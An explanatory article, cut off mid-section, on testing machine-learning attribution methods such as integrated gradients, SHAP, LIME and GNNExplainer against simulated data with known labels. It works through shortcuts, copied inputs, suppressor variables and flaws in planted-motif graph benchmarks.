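# Testing attribution methods on simulated data with known labels

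## Attribution methods and the use of simulated labels

An attribution method scores how much each input to a machine-learning model contributed to a particular prediction. For an image classifier, the inputs are pixels, and the scores form a heatmap over the image. For a model that predicts whether a molecule is toxic, the inputs may be atoms and bonds. Engineers use these scores to find faults in a model, and lenders or doctors may use them to explain a decision. Scientists sometimes treat the scores as findings about the world. For example, if one group of atoms gets most of the score, they may suspect that this group makes the molecule toxic.

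All of these uses require correct scores, but with real data there is nothing to check the scores against. A chemist can compare a predicted toxicity with a measured one, but no measurement yields the correct score for an atom. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on heatmaps for image classifiers, calls the correct explanation "fundamentally ill-defined" for real datasets because it depends on what the network has learned, which nobody knows in advance. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, report that every empirical check they could think of failed to separate the model's errors from the attribution method's. In one of their examples, a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, the method assigned part of the score to the leaf. The photograph alone cannot show whether the network uses leaves as a sign of butterflies, in which case the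 scores are right, or whether the method has made a mistake.

Comparing attribution methods with each other is only a limited test of their accuracy. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations ranked the inputs in the same order, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, notes that even methods in close agreement "can still be jointly wrong".

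To test an attribution method, researchers simulate data with labels produced by a rule they choose. They then train a model on the data and check whether the method picks out the inputs that the rule uses.

### Models, labels and drivers

An example x is a list of inputs x₁, …, xₙ. A labelling mechanism is the rule or simulation that turns an example into its label y. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, write it as y = h(x). The model is a second function, f, which training fits to many pairs of examples and labels. An attribution is the list of scores a₁, …, aₙ that an attribution method returns for one output f(x).

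Real labels come from natural processes or human decisions, such as those of a bank's loan officers, so the function h that produces them is unknown. Researchers who simulate data write h themselves, so they can list the drivers, meaning the inputs on which the label depends under h. They can then measure recovery, the degree to which an attribution ranks or scores the drivers above the other inputs. The model f may differ from h, so the inputs that drive the label may not be the inputs that drive the model.

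### How the methods compute their scores

The simplest methods use the gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, score each pixel by the absolute value of its derivative and call the result a saliency map. They reason that the size of a weight in a linear model measures how much its input matters, and that a network is roughly linear near any one image.

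Input times gradient multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero.

Both methods break down where the function goes flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the case f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is the operation, common in neural networks, that replaces negative numbers with zero. This function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though the whole output is due to it. Their remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the derivative along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ (a black image, say) to the actual example:

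IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the flat case, the average slope between 0 and 2 is ½, so the score is 2 · ½ = 1. Integrated gradients scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the network's output and splits it among the neurons of the layer below, typically in proportion to what each one fed in, then repeats the split until it reaches the inputs. The total stays the same at every layer. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines the method by constraints of this kind, so several splitting rules qualify. For one common rule, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves that the scores equal input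 times gradient whenever ReLU is the network's only nonlinearity, so agreement between the two methods on such a network is not evidence that either is correct.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the model's internals. It switches off parts of the example at random, by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a linear model with only a few terms to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original example. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution scores.

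SHAP borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known. Add the inputs one at a time, note how much v changes when input i comes in, and average that change over all possible orderings:

φᵢ = Σ over S not containing i of (|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

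The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so in practice software approximates the sum. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also showed that LIME's regression returns exactly these values if the variants have particular weights.

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) explains the predictions of graph neural networks, models that process a graph, such as atoms joined by bonds, by passing numerical messages along its edges. The method attaches an adjustable number between 0 and 1 to every edge, and similar numbers to the features of the nodes. It then tunes these numbers by gradient descent until a small part of the graph is enough to reproduce the model's prediction, with a penalty on the size of that part. The edges with high numbers form the explanation.

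### A product of two numbers

One example is the function f = x₁ · x₂, evaluated at (2, 3) with (0, 0) as the baseline. Its output is 6. The function involves no training or noise, and anyone can see everything it does.

The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is 3, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, which is 2. Input times gradient, a standard method, therefore scores the first input 2 · 3 = 6 and the second 3 · 2 = 6. Integrated gradients, another standard method, multiplies each input by the average of its derivative along the line. The point a fraction α of the way along is (2α, 3α). The derivative with respect to x₁ there is 3α, which averages 1.5, so the first input scores 2 · 1.5 = 3. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so the second input also scores 3 · 1 = 3.

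Attribution methods can give different scores without any arithmetic mistake. Suppose the output is x₁x₂, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. Setting either input to zero reduces the output from 6 to 0, so by this measure each input is responsible for all 6, and the scores total 12, twice the output. Integrated gradients divides the 6 between the two inputs. SHAP does the same if an absent input counts as zero, because in either ordering the first input adds nothing and the second adds 6, which averages to 3 each. Saliency gives x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of 2, and so ranks x₁ first. LIME's scores depend on its settings. An ordinary weighted linear fit to the four on-and-off combinations of the inputs gives each input 3 if all combinations count equally, and each score approaches 6 as the weights concentrate near the original point.

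Methods that satisfy completeness can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at the point (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients attributes the entire output of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley calculation gives each input one half. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and they concede that preferring one over the other seems "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey hold more generally that every method of this family depends on choices about what to compare the example with and how to divide the difference, and that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers.

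But suppose the product function also receives a third input, x₃, and ignores it. Every method above gives x₃ a score of zero and scores x₁ and x₂ higher. The methods therefore agree about which inputs matter, even though they disagree about how much x₁ and x₂ contribute. Anyone can tell which inputs matter by reading the function, and most tests with simulated labels rely on this.

### The test in five steps

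1. Write a labelling mechanism, and with it the list of drivers.
2. Generate examples and compute their labels.
3. Train a model on the examples and labels, leaving out any information about which inputs are drivers.
4. Run the attribution method on the model's predictions, usually for examples kept out of training.
5. Compare the scores with the drivers.

Shrikumar and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters. A sequence was positive if it contained both of two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG, and negative if it contained only one of them, once or twice. The remaining letters were random. Their network reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.907 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect), and most of its errors were on sequences where one of the patterns appeared by chance among the random letters. They then scored every letter in correctly classified sequences.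 Their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, gave high scores to both patterns, while input times gradient did not highlight GATA.

Simulated data with known labels can be generated in many ways. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a software package that adds a short pulse or oscillation to a noisy time series and records its location. Ying and colleagues planted small motifs in artificial graphs and made the node labels depend partly on them. GNNExplainer identified the motifs with up to 43.0% better accuracy than the other methods they tested. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places six kinds of geometric shape on crowded *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds that carry no information about the class. The data can also come from a physical simulation such as molecular dynamics, which computes how atoms move under given forces.

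Some researchers want amounts as well as a list, and that brings back the choice between 3 and 6. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses tables with 20 columns, most of them pure noise, and computes reference scores for the remaining columns. For its nonlinear rules it gets them by applying input times gradient to the true labelling function. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, label a table with three columns by whether

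0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

exceeds 0.6. All three inputs are drivers, so a bare list would be of no use. Their reference score for an input is the change in the trained model's output when that input drops by one step on a scale of a hundred.

Studies also differ over which predictions to explain. Amiri, Weber and colleagues, in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, generated labels from equations for loan decisions and for the energy used in travel, trained neural networks on them, and compared LIME's coefficients with coefficients fitted to the generated data. They gave LIME only examples that the networks had classified correctly, arguing that a wrong prediction would distort its explanation and make the assessment unfair. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues accepted a time-series classifier with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision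 and recall, with 1 as the maximum) of 0.63. Their test did not require an accurate model because its reference comes from how the model responds to a change in its inputs, whether or not the model has learned the labelling rule.

### From recovery to trust

Suppose an attribution method passes the test by ranking the drivers at the top in nearly every example. Four more premises are needed to conclude that its explanations are trustworthy, including on models for which no list of drivers exists.

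1. The list of drivers is right. The label depends on every input on the list and on nothing else.
2. The model uses the drivers. Baer spells out the usual reasoning: if the planted feature is the only information in the data that separates the classes, and the model is accurate, then the model probably relies on that feature.
3. The score measures agreement. The number that comes out of the fifth step is higher when the attribution matches the list better, and not for some other reason.
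4. The result carries over. A method that recovered the drivers for this model will also pick out the inputs that matter to other models, trained on other data.

If the first three premises hold, we can conclude that the method explained one model correctly on one set of simulated data. Any broader conclusion also requires the fourth. Interpreting a failed test requires the first three premises as well. When input times gradient missed GATA, this was evidence against the method only if the network had been using GATA.

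## Inputs that drive the label and inputs that drive the model

High accuracy does not show that a model uses the inputs that drive the label, because a model can give the right label every time without using any of them.

Input i is a driver if changing it alone can change the label, meaning that the labelling mechanism h gives different labels to some two examples that differ only in input i. The label-level ground truth is the set of all drivers. Replacing h with the model f in this definition gives the model-level ground truth, the set of inputs that the model uses. The two examples need not occur in the data, as long as h or f has an output for them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues draw the same distinction and want explanations judged by what the model does, "even if the model relies on spurious or undesirable correlations".

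Plausibility is how well an attribution agrees with what people know about the task, which for simulated data means the inputs that drive the label. Faithfulness is how well it agrees with what the model computes. The two differ when the model doesn't use the same inputs that drive the label. A model may ignore one of those inputs, or it may use a shortcut, an input that predicts the label in the training data without driving it. It may also use a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the label by itself but helps the model cancel noise in another input.

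### A copied input

Suppose each example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are either 0 or 1, and the label equals x₁. In the data, x₂ is a copy of x₁, so the only examples are (0, 0) with label 0 and (1, 1) with label 1. The only driver is x₁, because the mechanism would give (1, 0) the label 1 and (0, 1) the label 0, although neither example appears in the data.

A model that uses only x₂, so that f(x) = x₂, is 100% accurate on the training data and on any test data from the same source. At (1, 1), its derivative is 0 with respect to x₁ and 1 with respect to x₂, so input times gradient returns the scores (0, 1), as does integrated gradients with a zero baseline. These scores describe the model correctly. But grading against the list of drivers would give them zero, and would give full marks to a broken method that returned (1, 0), because x₁ is the only driver.

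The difference matters when one input no longer copies the other. At the input (1, 0), the label is 1 but the model outputs 0. An engineer who had seen attribution scores of (0, 1) could have predicted this error, but scores of (1, 0) would have led them to expect the correct output.

The two inputs are always equal, so a model that uses x₁ fits the data as well as one that uses x₂, and any linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ whose weights add up to 1 fits perfectly. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error times the corresponding input, so both weights always change by the same amount and the gap between them stays at its random initial value. Weights that start at 0.1 and 0.5 end at 0.3 and 0.7, while weights that start at 0.5 and 0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3. Both models have the same list of drivers and the same perfect accuracy, but a faithful method has to give them different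 scores.

Something similar happens in self-interpretable graph neural networks, which produce an explanation with each prediction. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2025) reports that these networks give inconsistent explanations when trained with different random seeds. The paper attributes this to redundancy in the explanations, because training does too little to keep them concise. So the networks may differ less in the inputs they use than in the explanations they give.

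### What a pass or a fail shows

A single prediction falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the model uses the inputs that drive the label and whether the attribution is faithful to the model.

| | Faithful attribution | Unfaithful attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses the drivers and nothing else | Pass | Fail |
| Model uses other inputs instead | Fail | Usually a fail, but a pass if the false scores land on the drivers |

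If the researcher knows that the model uses exactly the inputs that drive the label, a pass means that the attribution is faithful. Otherwise, the model may have learned something else, and an attribution could pass even though it describes the model incorrectly. A fail is even harder to interpret, because the method, the model or both may be at fault.

In benchmarks, false scores can fairly easily land on the drivers, because the drivers are often conspicuous, such as a small regular shape in a random graph. A method that tends to highlight such shapes will find them whatever the model is doing.

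Zhao et al. (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, built graphs from two parts, a motif and a larger base graph, and controlled how strongly each type of motif was associated with a particular type of base graph. They used this association to train a deliberately biased network. They then applied PGExplainer, a relative of GNNExplainer that learns to mark important edges for many predictions at once. Its explanations of the biased network resembled those of a network trained without the bias and still agreed closely with the motifs, so a researcher who scored them against the motifs would have found little wrong. Zhao et al. count this result as a failure because a good explanation should have exposed the bias. They also grant that nobody knows the correct explanation for the biased network. It may have used the motif as well as the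 base graph, so the experiment can't be used to measure how wrong PGExplainer was.

Replacing the list of inputs that drive the label with a faithfulness metric does not solve the problem. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (2026) shows that many self-explaining networks can reach the best possible accuracy while their explanations are unrelated to how they infer the labels. Most faithfulness metrics can fail to detect this.

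### Different uses of the same words

Not everyone would call a comparison with the inputs that drive the label a test of plausibility. A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, classifies a comparison with a generated rationale as a test of "fidelity", its term for faithfulness, if the data allow only one rationale. It classifies the comparison as a test of plausibility if the rationale comes from human judgement.

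This usage is justified when there is only one way to get the labels right, because a model that gets them right must then be using it, and the two ground truths coincide. The copied-input data do not meet this condition, since a model can get the labels right by reading either input. DFKI acknowledges that synthetic datasets do not always meet it, and that all such comparisons rely on the inference Baer spelled out, from accurate predictions to the intended rationale. The catalogue also repeats a recommendation to evaluate only predictions that are correct and sufficiently confident. This excludes some bad models, but not the one that reads x₂, which is right on every example and could be arbitrarily confident.

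*BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, uses "plausibility" to mean a property of the model. It compares explanations with the reasons people have given for the same answers, and treats agreement as a sign of whether the model is right for the right reasons. This works only if the explanations are already faithful to the model. Researchers who test an attribution method instead assume that the model is right for the right reasons, and use the same agreement to score the method. Agreement alone can't show both that the model is right for the right reasons and that the method is faithful.

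It is safest to treat a comparison between attributions and the inputs that drive the label as a measure of plausibility, and to call it a measure of faithfulness only when separate evidence shows that the model uses those inputs.

### The case against planted motifs

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) argued that the usual benchmarks for graph neural networks lack that evidence. These benchmarks follow Ying and colleagues in planting a motif in a graph and treating the motif's edges as the correct explanation. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) also found common pitfalls in how researchers generate synthetic data for such tests.

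*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reviews Faber and colleagues' argument point by point and reports that they still preferred simulated data to the main alternative, which is to delete the highlighted part of a graph and see whether the prediction changes. Suppose graphs belong to a class if they contain motif A or motif B. When a graph contains both, deleting either one leaves the prediction unchanged, so each looks unimportant. Deletion also produces graphs unlike any in the training data. A known ground truth avoids both problems as long as the network uses it, but Faber and colleagues gave several reasons why it might not.

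Redundant evidence is one reason the inputs that drive the model can differ from those that drive the label. If part of a motif is enough to identify the class, the network doesn't need the rest, and a faithful explanation will leave it out. This could happen with the standard house motif, a square with a triangle on top that has five nodes and six edges. If triangles are rare in the rest of the graph, the triangle alone will usually be enough to identify the house.

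In that case a network that detected only triangles could be almost as accurate as one that detected houses. A faithful explanation of it would contain three of the six edges in the reference, and a researcher would conclude that the method had missed half of the answer. A method that returned all six edges, including three that the network does not use, would get a perfect score. This example shows what the data might permit, not that any trained network relies on the triangle alone.

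That step requires a network whose workings people can read. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Faber, Martinkus and Wattenhofer, 2022) builds one by training a graph neural network and then replacing its internal components with small decision trees. The network was 100% accurate on a benchmark called Tree-Cycle, where the task is to find the nodes of a ring attached to a binary tree. Ring nodes can have exactly two neighbours, but no tree node does except the root, so the network identifies the ring by checking whether a node is next to one with two neighbours. It decides in its second layer, when information has travelled only two steps, too few for any node to receive information from the whole ring. The reference explanation is the full ring, but most of it plays no part in the decision.

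The same team found an even clearer mismatch in a benchmark called BA-2Motifs, where every graph contains either a house or a ring. Their network was again 100% accurate, but it had learned nothing about rings. Its final rule was that a graph with at least five house nodes is a house graph and anything else is a ring graph. Faber and colleagues had warned that a network can output one class by default and use evidence only for the other, which they called a bias term. For a graph with a house, the explanation covered the house. For a graph with a ring, only one node of the ring received a high score, which a test would count as a failure of the explanation. These results come from one unusual architecture, and an ordinary network might learn to recognise both shapes. But they show that a network can be perfectly accurate on these benchmarks while ignoring most of the reference, as some networks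 that learned shortcuts did on molecules labelled by a rule.

A network that has not learned the task is not using the motif, so an explanation that misses the motif may accurately describe a bad network. Researchers can guard against this by checking the network's accuracy first. An architecture that forces the network to process other parts of the graph along with the motif is a harder problem, because then even a well-trained network has no explanation that consists of the motif alone.

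These reasons all concern undeserved failures, but Faber and colleagues also pointed to undeserved passes, which occur when a trivial procedure can recover the reference. In some benchmarks it is enough to highlight the nearest neighbours of the node in question, or the nodes with a high personalized PageRank, which measures how often a random walk that keeps returning to that node visits each of the others. Neither procedure uses the model. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) later compared representative explanation methods and found that personalized PageRank performed best on the synthetic benchmarks. A method can therefore do well on those benchmarks without providing any information about the model, so a high score there does not seem to be evidence in its favour.

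Under this argument, simulated ground truth can still be useful if the data require the network to use the whole reference to predict the label correctly, and the network cannot infer the label from proximity alone. Faber and colleagues proposed three benchmarks of this kind, but none of the methods they tested did well on all three.

### Better data and what they leave open

Agarwal and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem with GraphXAI, a software library that includes ShapeGGen, a generator of artificial graphs. ShapeGGen plants motifs throughout a graph so that every node has at least one nearby, and a node's class depends on how many are nearby. The aim is a task that has one correct explanation and that networks can learn but trivial baselines cannot solve. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, SubgraphX, which searches through subgraphs and scores them with Shapley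 values, performed best on these graphs. Gradient-based methods performed best on three real-world datasets, modified so that each had a unique explanation.

Careful design of this kind deals with several of the faults. In particular, a researcher can check directly whether a network is accurate and whether PageRank finds the reference. But the generator cannot control what the network learns. Its standard graphs still use the house motif, and a network that has to count houses could presumably count triangles instead. The generator also gives each node some numerical features derived from the label. A network could use these features to predict the label and ignore the motifs, but the reference would still list the motifs.

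GraphXAI also allows for every valid explanation when scoring data that has more than one, such as molecules that either of two chemical groups can make mutagenic. This avoids penalizing a method for choosing one group over the other, but it does not establish which group the network used. If a test of the copied-input model accepted either input as correct, both the faithful scores (0, 1) and the false scores (1, 0) would pass.

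Results from other benchmarks suggest that this gap matters in practice. Longa and colleagues (2022), whose work is described in the same review, also tried to follow the recommendations of Faber and colleagues. They found that the best method varied by dataset and that methods that worked for some network architectures failed for others. The inputs that drive the label are the same for every architecture. Some methods may suit some architectures better, or the architectures may use different inputs, and comparing attributions with the inputs that drive the label cannot distinguish these explanations.

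Separating them takes evidence about the model itself. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, whose reference scores come from changes to the model's inputs, write the general rule as

gᵢ = f(x) − f(x without part i)

For the model that uses x₂, setting x₁ to zero at (1, 1) changes nothing and setting x₂ to zero lowers the output by 1, so the reference is correctly (0, 1). But if a model outputs 1 when either input is 1, removing just one input at (1, 1) has no effect. Both inputs then get a reference score of zero, although the output depends entirely on them. The objection about motif A and motif B therefore also applies to the model.

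Rathee and colleagues pick nodes that a graph neural network classifies wrongly and connect each one to training nodes that carry its correct label. They retrain the network on the altered graph, then take the nodes it now classifies correctly and count how many of the added edges the explanation contains. The switch from a wrong answer to a right one is better evidence that the network relies on the added edges than the presence of a seeded motif. It is weaker evidence about any single edge, because the edges added to a node all connect it to nodes with the same label, and the network may need only a few of them. A stricter alternative is to set the model's weights by hand, so that researchers know which inputs it uses.

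### True to the model or true to the data

The right ground truth depends on what the explanation is for, although so far the model-level one has looked like the right standard and the label-level one like a risky stand-in for it. Chen and colleagues (2020) argued this for SHAP in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*.

SHAP uses v(S), the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known, which can be computed in two ways. The first holds the known inputs fixed and draws the others from the data as if they were unrelated to the known ones. The second draws the others only from examples where the known inputs have the same values, so x₁ = 1 implies x₂ = 1. The two methods give different results when one input is a copy of the other.

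Suppose half of the examples are (1, 1) and half are (0, 0), and we want to explain the output of f(x) = x₂ at (1, 1). The expected output is ½ when neither input is known and 1 when x₂ is known. Attribution methods differ in the expected output they use when only x₁ is known. If x₂ is treated as independent of x₁, the expected output stays at ½, and averaging each input's contribution over the two orderings gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of ½. If x₂ is instead assumed to equal x₁, as it does in the data, the expected output rises to 1. Each input then adds ½ when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so both score ¼.

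The scores (0, ½) are true to the model. They suit a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change, because changing x₁ alone would not alter the decision. Their weakness is that they depend on the model's output for examples such as (1, 0), which never occur, so the model was never trained on them.

The scores (¼, ¼) are true to the data, in that they credit every input that carries information about the prediction. Biologists choosing genes for further experiments may prefer this. The expression levels of many genes rise and fall together, and a network may use only one gene from such a group because of its random starting weights, but a biologist would rather see the whole group. The drawback is that an input the model never uses can get a positive score.

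An auditor could want scores that are true to the model or scores that are true to the data. Suppose x₁ is an applicant's ethnicity and x₂ is a postcode that matches it perfectly. The first kind of score correctly shows that the lender's model does not use ethnicity. The second gives ethnicity half the credit, which is a useful warning that the postcode may be a proxy for it.

Neither set of scores identifies x₁ as the only driver. The two columns of data are identical, so the data can't show that x₁ sets the label. A scientist could find this out only by changing x₁ in the world and observing the result. Being "true to the data" is therefore a weaker standard than agreeing with the labelling mechanism.

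For scientific discovery, the goal is still agreement with the mechanism, and comparing an explanation with the inputs that drive the label is a reasonable test of the whole chain from data to model to explanation. A chemist looking for the group of atoms that makes a molecule toxic ends up with the wrong group if the network learned a shortcut or if the attribution method misdescribed the network. An auditor has to distinguish these two cases, because a faithful explanation that reveals a shortcut is a success for the audit, even though it scores zero against the inputs that drive the label.

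## When an input counts as important

Researchers can disagree about which inputs an attribution should highlight even when they know exactly how the labels were generated and what the model computes. The standard example is a suppressor variable, which helps a model only by cancelling noise in another input.

### An input that cancels noise

Suppose a simulation picks a label z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and some noise d from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. It then computes two inputs:

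x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

The best linear model is f = x₁ − x₂, which always equals z. At z = 1 and d = 2, the inputs are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. The derivative is 1 with respect to x₁ and −1 with respect to x₂, so input times gradient gives scores of 3 and −2. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores. At z = −1 and d = 2, the scores are 1 and −2, so x₂ has the score with the larger magnitude.

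Guessing the label from x₂ alone is right half the time, which is no better than chance. Guessing from the sign of x₁ alone is right about 69% of the time. Using both inputs gives the right label every time, because x₂ shows how much of x₁ is noise.

Whether the score of −2 is a false positive depends on the choice of ground truth. It is not a false positive under the model-level ground truth, because the output changes when x₂ changes and x₁ stays fixed.

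The label-level ground truth is less clear, because "labelling mechanism" can mean two things here. It can mean the rule that turns the inputs into the label, h = x₁ − x₂. This rule gives (3, 2) the label +1 and (3, 4) the label −1, so x₂ is a driver and its score is correct. It can also mean the process that generated the data, which drew the label first and computed the inputs from it. In that process, overwriting either input would leave z unchanged. If a driver has to be a cause of the label, this example has none, and both scores are false positives.

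A third possible list contains only x₁, because the simulation put the label into that input alone. Benchmarks with planted shapes usually make their lists this way. On this list, x₁ is correct and x₂ is a false positive.

### Association or use

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* for a requirement that leads to the third list. This requirement, the statistical association property, is that a method may give an input a non-zero score only if the input and the label are statistically dependent. In the example, x₁ meets this condition and x₂ does not. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and a method that scored every input zero would satisfy it. It also allows non-zero scores for shortcuts, since an exact copy of a driver is as strongly associated with the label as the driver itself.

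Most common methods lack this property. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores for a version of the example in which the noise in the two inputs is only partly correlated. Most of the methods they studied gave the suppressor a non-zero score. The best model's weight on x₂, divided by its weight on x₁, is −c·s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation of the noise in the two inputs and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is ten times s₂, the weight on x₂ is eight times as large in magnitude as the weight on x₁, so a saliency map ranks the suppressor first.

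Haufe and colleagues object to such scores because people can draw the wrong conclusions from them. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age may wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor or that the model is faulty. Similarly, a hiring model may put weight on an applicant's sex to remove the influence of sex from another input.

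Even the sign of a score can mislead. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulate patients who eat breakfast before a blood test, with

glucose = 85 + 0.4 · carbohydrates + 40 · diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes in this simulation. But for a given glucose reading, a larger breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because the breakfast accounts for more of the glucose. Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, and a careless reader could take this to mean that carbohydrates protect against the disease.

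The opposing argument is that an attribution is supposed to describe the model, and the model uses x₂. If the sensor that records x₂ fails and reads 5 instead of 2, the output at x₁ = 3 goes from 1 to −2 and the prediction is wrong. An engineer told that x₂ was unimportant would not know to check that sensor. The engineer also could not drop x₂ to save money, because accuracy would fall from 100% to 69%. For the same reason, a method that highlights x₂ will do well on a test that deletes highly scored inputs and measures the damage. Such tests are designed to work this way, though Haufe and colleagues regard it as a defect.

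On this model, no method can satisfy both the association property and sensitivity, an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed. Under sensitivity, if an example and its baseline differ in one input and get different outputs, that input must have a non-zero score. If the baseline for (3, 2) is (3, 0), only x₂ differs, and the output goes from 3 to 1. The score for x₂ must then be non-zero to satisfy sensitivity but zero to satisfy the association property.

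Both sides agree on the facts of the example. The output changes if x₂ changes alone. If the noise d changes, x₁ and x₂ move together and the output stays the same, which makes Haufe and colleagues doubt whether the model is really "using" x₂. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that a suppressor is independent of the label by itself but depends on it once the other input is known. The two sides disagree about which of these relations a score should express, and so about what a reader may conclude from a high score.

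Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of every input the model uses, and that no single explanation can serve every purpose. It therefore seems wrong to call x₂ a false positive without saying what the explanation is for. A score for x₂ correctly describes the model, but it misleads anyone who reads it as a clue about the label. A benchmark that penalises this score is testing for inputs that carry information about the label, not for faithfulness to the model.

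### Methods that discount suppressors

Some methods are designed to satisfy the association property. The Pattern approach, for linear models, relates the model's output to each input separately instead of using the weights directly. In the example, the covariance with the output is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the suppressor x₂ is not counted as important. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extend the idea in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model near one example, as LIME does, and then converts its weights in a similar way. They report fewer false positives than with other methods on a benchmark of non-linear tasks.

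Martin and Haufe modify the Shapley value instead. They start from the expected label given the known inputs. At (3, 2) this is 0 when nothing is known, 0 when only x₂ is known, about 0.64 when only x₁ is known, and 1 when both are known. Averaging each input's contribution over the two orderings gives x₁ a score of 0.82 and x₂ a score of 0.18. All of x₂'s score comes from the ordering in which it is added after x₁.

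The cc-Shapley version treats the inputs that arrived earlier as if someone had set them by hand. If someone sets x₁ to 3, it no longer depends on z, so learning x₂ adds nothing and the score of x₂ falls to 0. The score of x₁ stays at 0.82, because setting x₂ by hand and then observing x₁ still reveals the label. The scores now add up to less than the label of 1. The calculation also requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and researchers seldom have one outside simulations.

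### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested whether suppressors cause trouble in images. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain a T or an L made of four blocks, or both. There are four tasks:

- **Linear:** one class has a T near the top left and the other has an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
- **Multiplicative:** the shapes and positions are the same, but the shape shrinks the background values towards zero.
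- **Rigid:** the T or L can appear anywhere, in any of four rotations.
- **XOR:** every image contains both shapes, each either added to the background or subtracted from it, and the class depends on whether the two have the same sign.

The background is independent noise in every pixel, the same kind of noise blurred, or a photograph. Blurring creates suppressors because neighbouring pixels then share much of their noise. A pixel just outside the shape is unrelated to the class, but a model can use it to estimate and subtract the noise under the shape, as f subtracts x₂ from x₁.

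The experiment used 40,000 images for each combination of task and background. The models were a logistic regression (for the linear task only), a fully connected network and a convolutional network. Clark and colleagues set the strength of the shapes so that test accuracy was at least 80%. They then ran 16 attribution methods on test images that every suitable model had classified correctly. They measured how well the attribution scores matched the shape, for instance by the share of the total score that fell on it. For comparison, they used four maps that don't depend on the model: two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself.

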